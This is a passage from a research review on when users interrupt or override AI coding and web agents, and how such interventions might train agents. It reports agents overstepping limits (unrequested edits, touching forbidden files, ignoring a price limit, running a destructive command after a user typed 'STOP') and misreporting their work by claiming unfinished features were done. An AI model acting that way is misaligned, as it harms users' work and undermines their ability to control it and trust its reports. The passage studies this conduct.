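The second reason is largely the same impatience people show with stalled robots. The last three reasons, 19% in total, need not involve any mistake by the agent. A learner that penalised the step before every interruption would therefore often punish acceptable work. The listed reasons cover only about two-thirds of the interruptions, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking Claude's classifications against the actual sessions.

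In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than the user had asked for (51%). Less common reasons were that the agent was about to modify files it shouldn't touch (35%) or run a risky command (34%). These last two are the clearest cases of anticipatory overrides. The percentages are shares of developers, not of overrides, so they don't measure how often people intervene in anticipation.

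### Taking over from web agents

Guo and colleagues recorded 20 people using a web agent for 400 tasks, half of them standard and half chosen by the participants. Participants could pause the agent, act in its place and hand control back. They stepped in when it clicked the wrong thing, got stuck in a loop or struggled with a complicated page. Some also stopped it to prevent mistakes, especially after earlier failures.

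Other interventions concerned preferences that the user had not stated. A participant might ask for toothpaste and mention the brand only after seeing the agent choose another one. The wrong brand was in the user's forbidden set from the start, even if the user didn't think about brands until the agent's choice appeared. Part of the delay in such an override is the time the user takes to discover what they want, and none of the driving models includes that time.

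Guo and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by how often they intervened, how much they did themselves, when they acted and whether they handed control back. "Collaborative" users intervened earlier and usually returned control, while "takeover" users intervened late and tended to keep it. Part of this difference may come from how timing was measured. They divided the position of each human step by the number of steps in the task, then averaged the results. Someone who takes over at step 4 of a 10-step task and returns control after one step averages 0.4, while someone who takes over at the same point and finishes the task averages 0.7. To compare timing, a learner should use only the first step of each takeover.

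They also trained language models to predict when people would intervene. For each intervention, the timing score is

σ(correct − 0.2 · Σ d²) / σ(1)

where "correct" is 1 if the model predicts the right step and 0 otherwise, d is how many steps too early each false alarm comes, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A correct prediction preceded by one false alarm scores 0.94 if the alarm is one step early and 0.42 if it is three steps early. The best model averaged 0.303, compared with 0.151 for a rule that predicts an intervention at every step.

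The score treats the moment the person intervened as the correct one. If the agent ignored a price limit at step 6 and the user noticed at step 9, a model that flags the mistake at step 6 loses points for being early. A high score would therefore show that a model can predict when people intervene, including their delays, but not that it has found the step they object to.

### After the damage

*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 publicly reported incidents in which coding agents did something users had not expected or controls failed. No report described the user noticing the problem before the action began. Users noticed during the action in nine cases, after it but before further effects in five, and only after damage had occurred in 16. But Yan included only incidents with real consequences, so users who foresaw a problem and prevented it were unlikely to appear.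 The sample therefore doesn't show that early detection is rare.

The incidents show that stopping an agent may not end the problem. Users' interventions fully contained the problem in six cases, partly in eight, and not at all in eight. One user typed "STOP" when an agent began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing but then, without checking for unsaved work, tried to reverse its changes with a destructive command. A blame window that ends at the override would leave out that command.

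When users undo an agent's work, they often leave no message to interpret. In SWE-chat, users deleted about 30% of the code the agent wrote before saving the rest to the project's history. Some of the deleted code may have been a useful experiment or temporary code for finding a bug, so a deletion isn't always an objection. If a user abandoned everything the agent wrote, the session never entered the data.

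### Tracing an objection to a step

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 cases where a user's pushback revealed a problem. The model read whole sessions because an objection in turn 8 may make sense only in light of an instruction in turn 3. In about 38% of the cases, the agent broke an explicit constraint. In about 23%, it misreported its own work, for example by claiming that a feature was finished when it still failed. A user who believes such a claim has no reason to object until they test the feature.

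In 27% of the cases, the cause wasn't clear from the conversation. Tang and colleagues counted a problem only if the user mentioned it, so silent corrections are also missing. When the agent did more than the user had asked for, the developer took over in 13% of the visible resolutions, the highest share for any kind of problem. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than explaining what to reverse. A learner that reads only messages may therefore miss many objections to overreach.

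Code has an advantage over driving data here because the agent's edits can be replayed. Baumann and colleagues do this to trace which lines the agent wrote and which survived. The same method could link a deleted line to the step that produced it, even if the user deleted it hours later. This would locate the unwanted code more precisely than an interruption does, although the mistaken decision behind it might still lie many steps earlier.

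It is harder to tell whether the user was paying attention. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, so a learner can't assume that a typical user is watching. A coding tool could record whether the agent's window was open and in view, but that would not prove that anyone was reading it.
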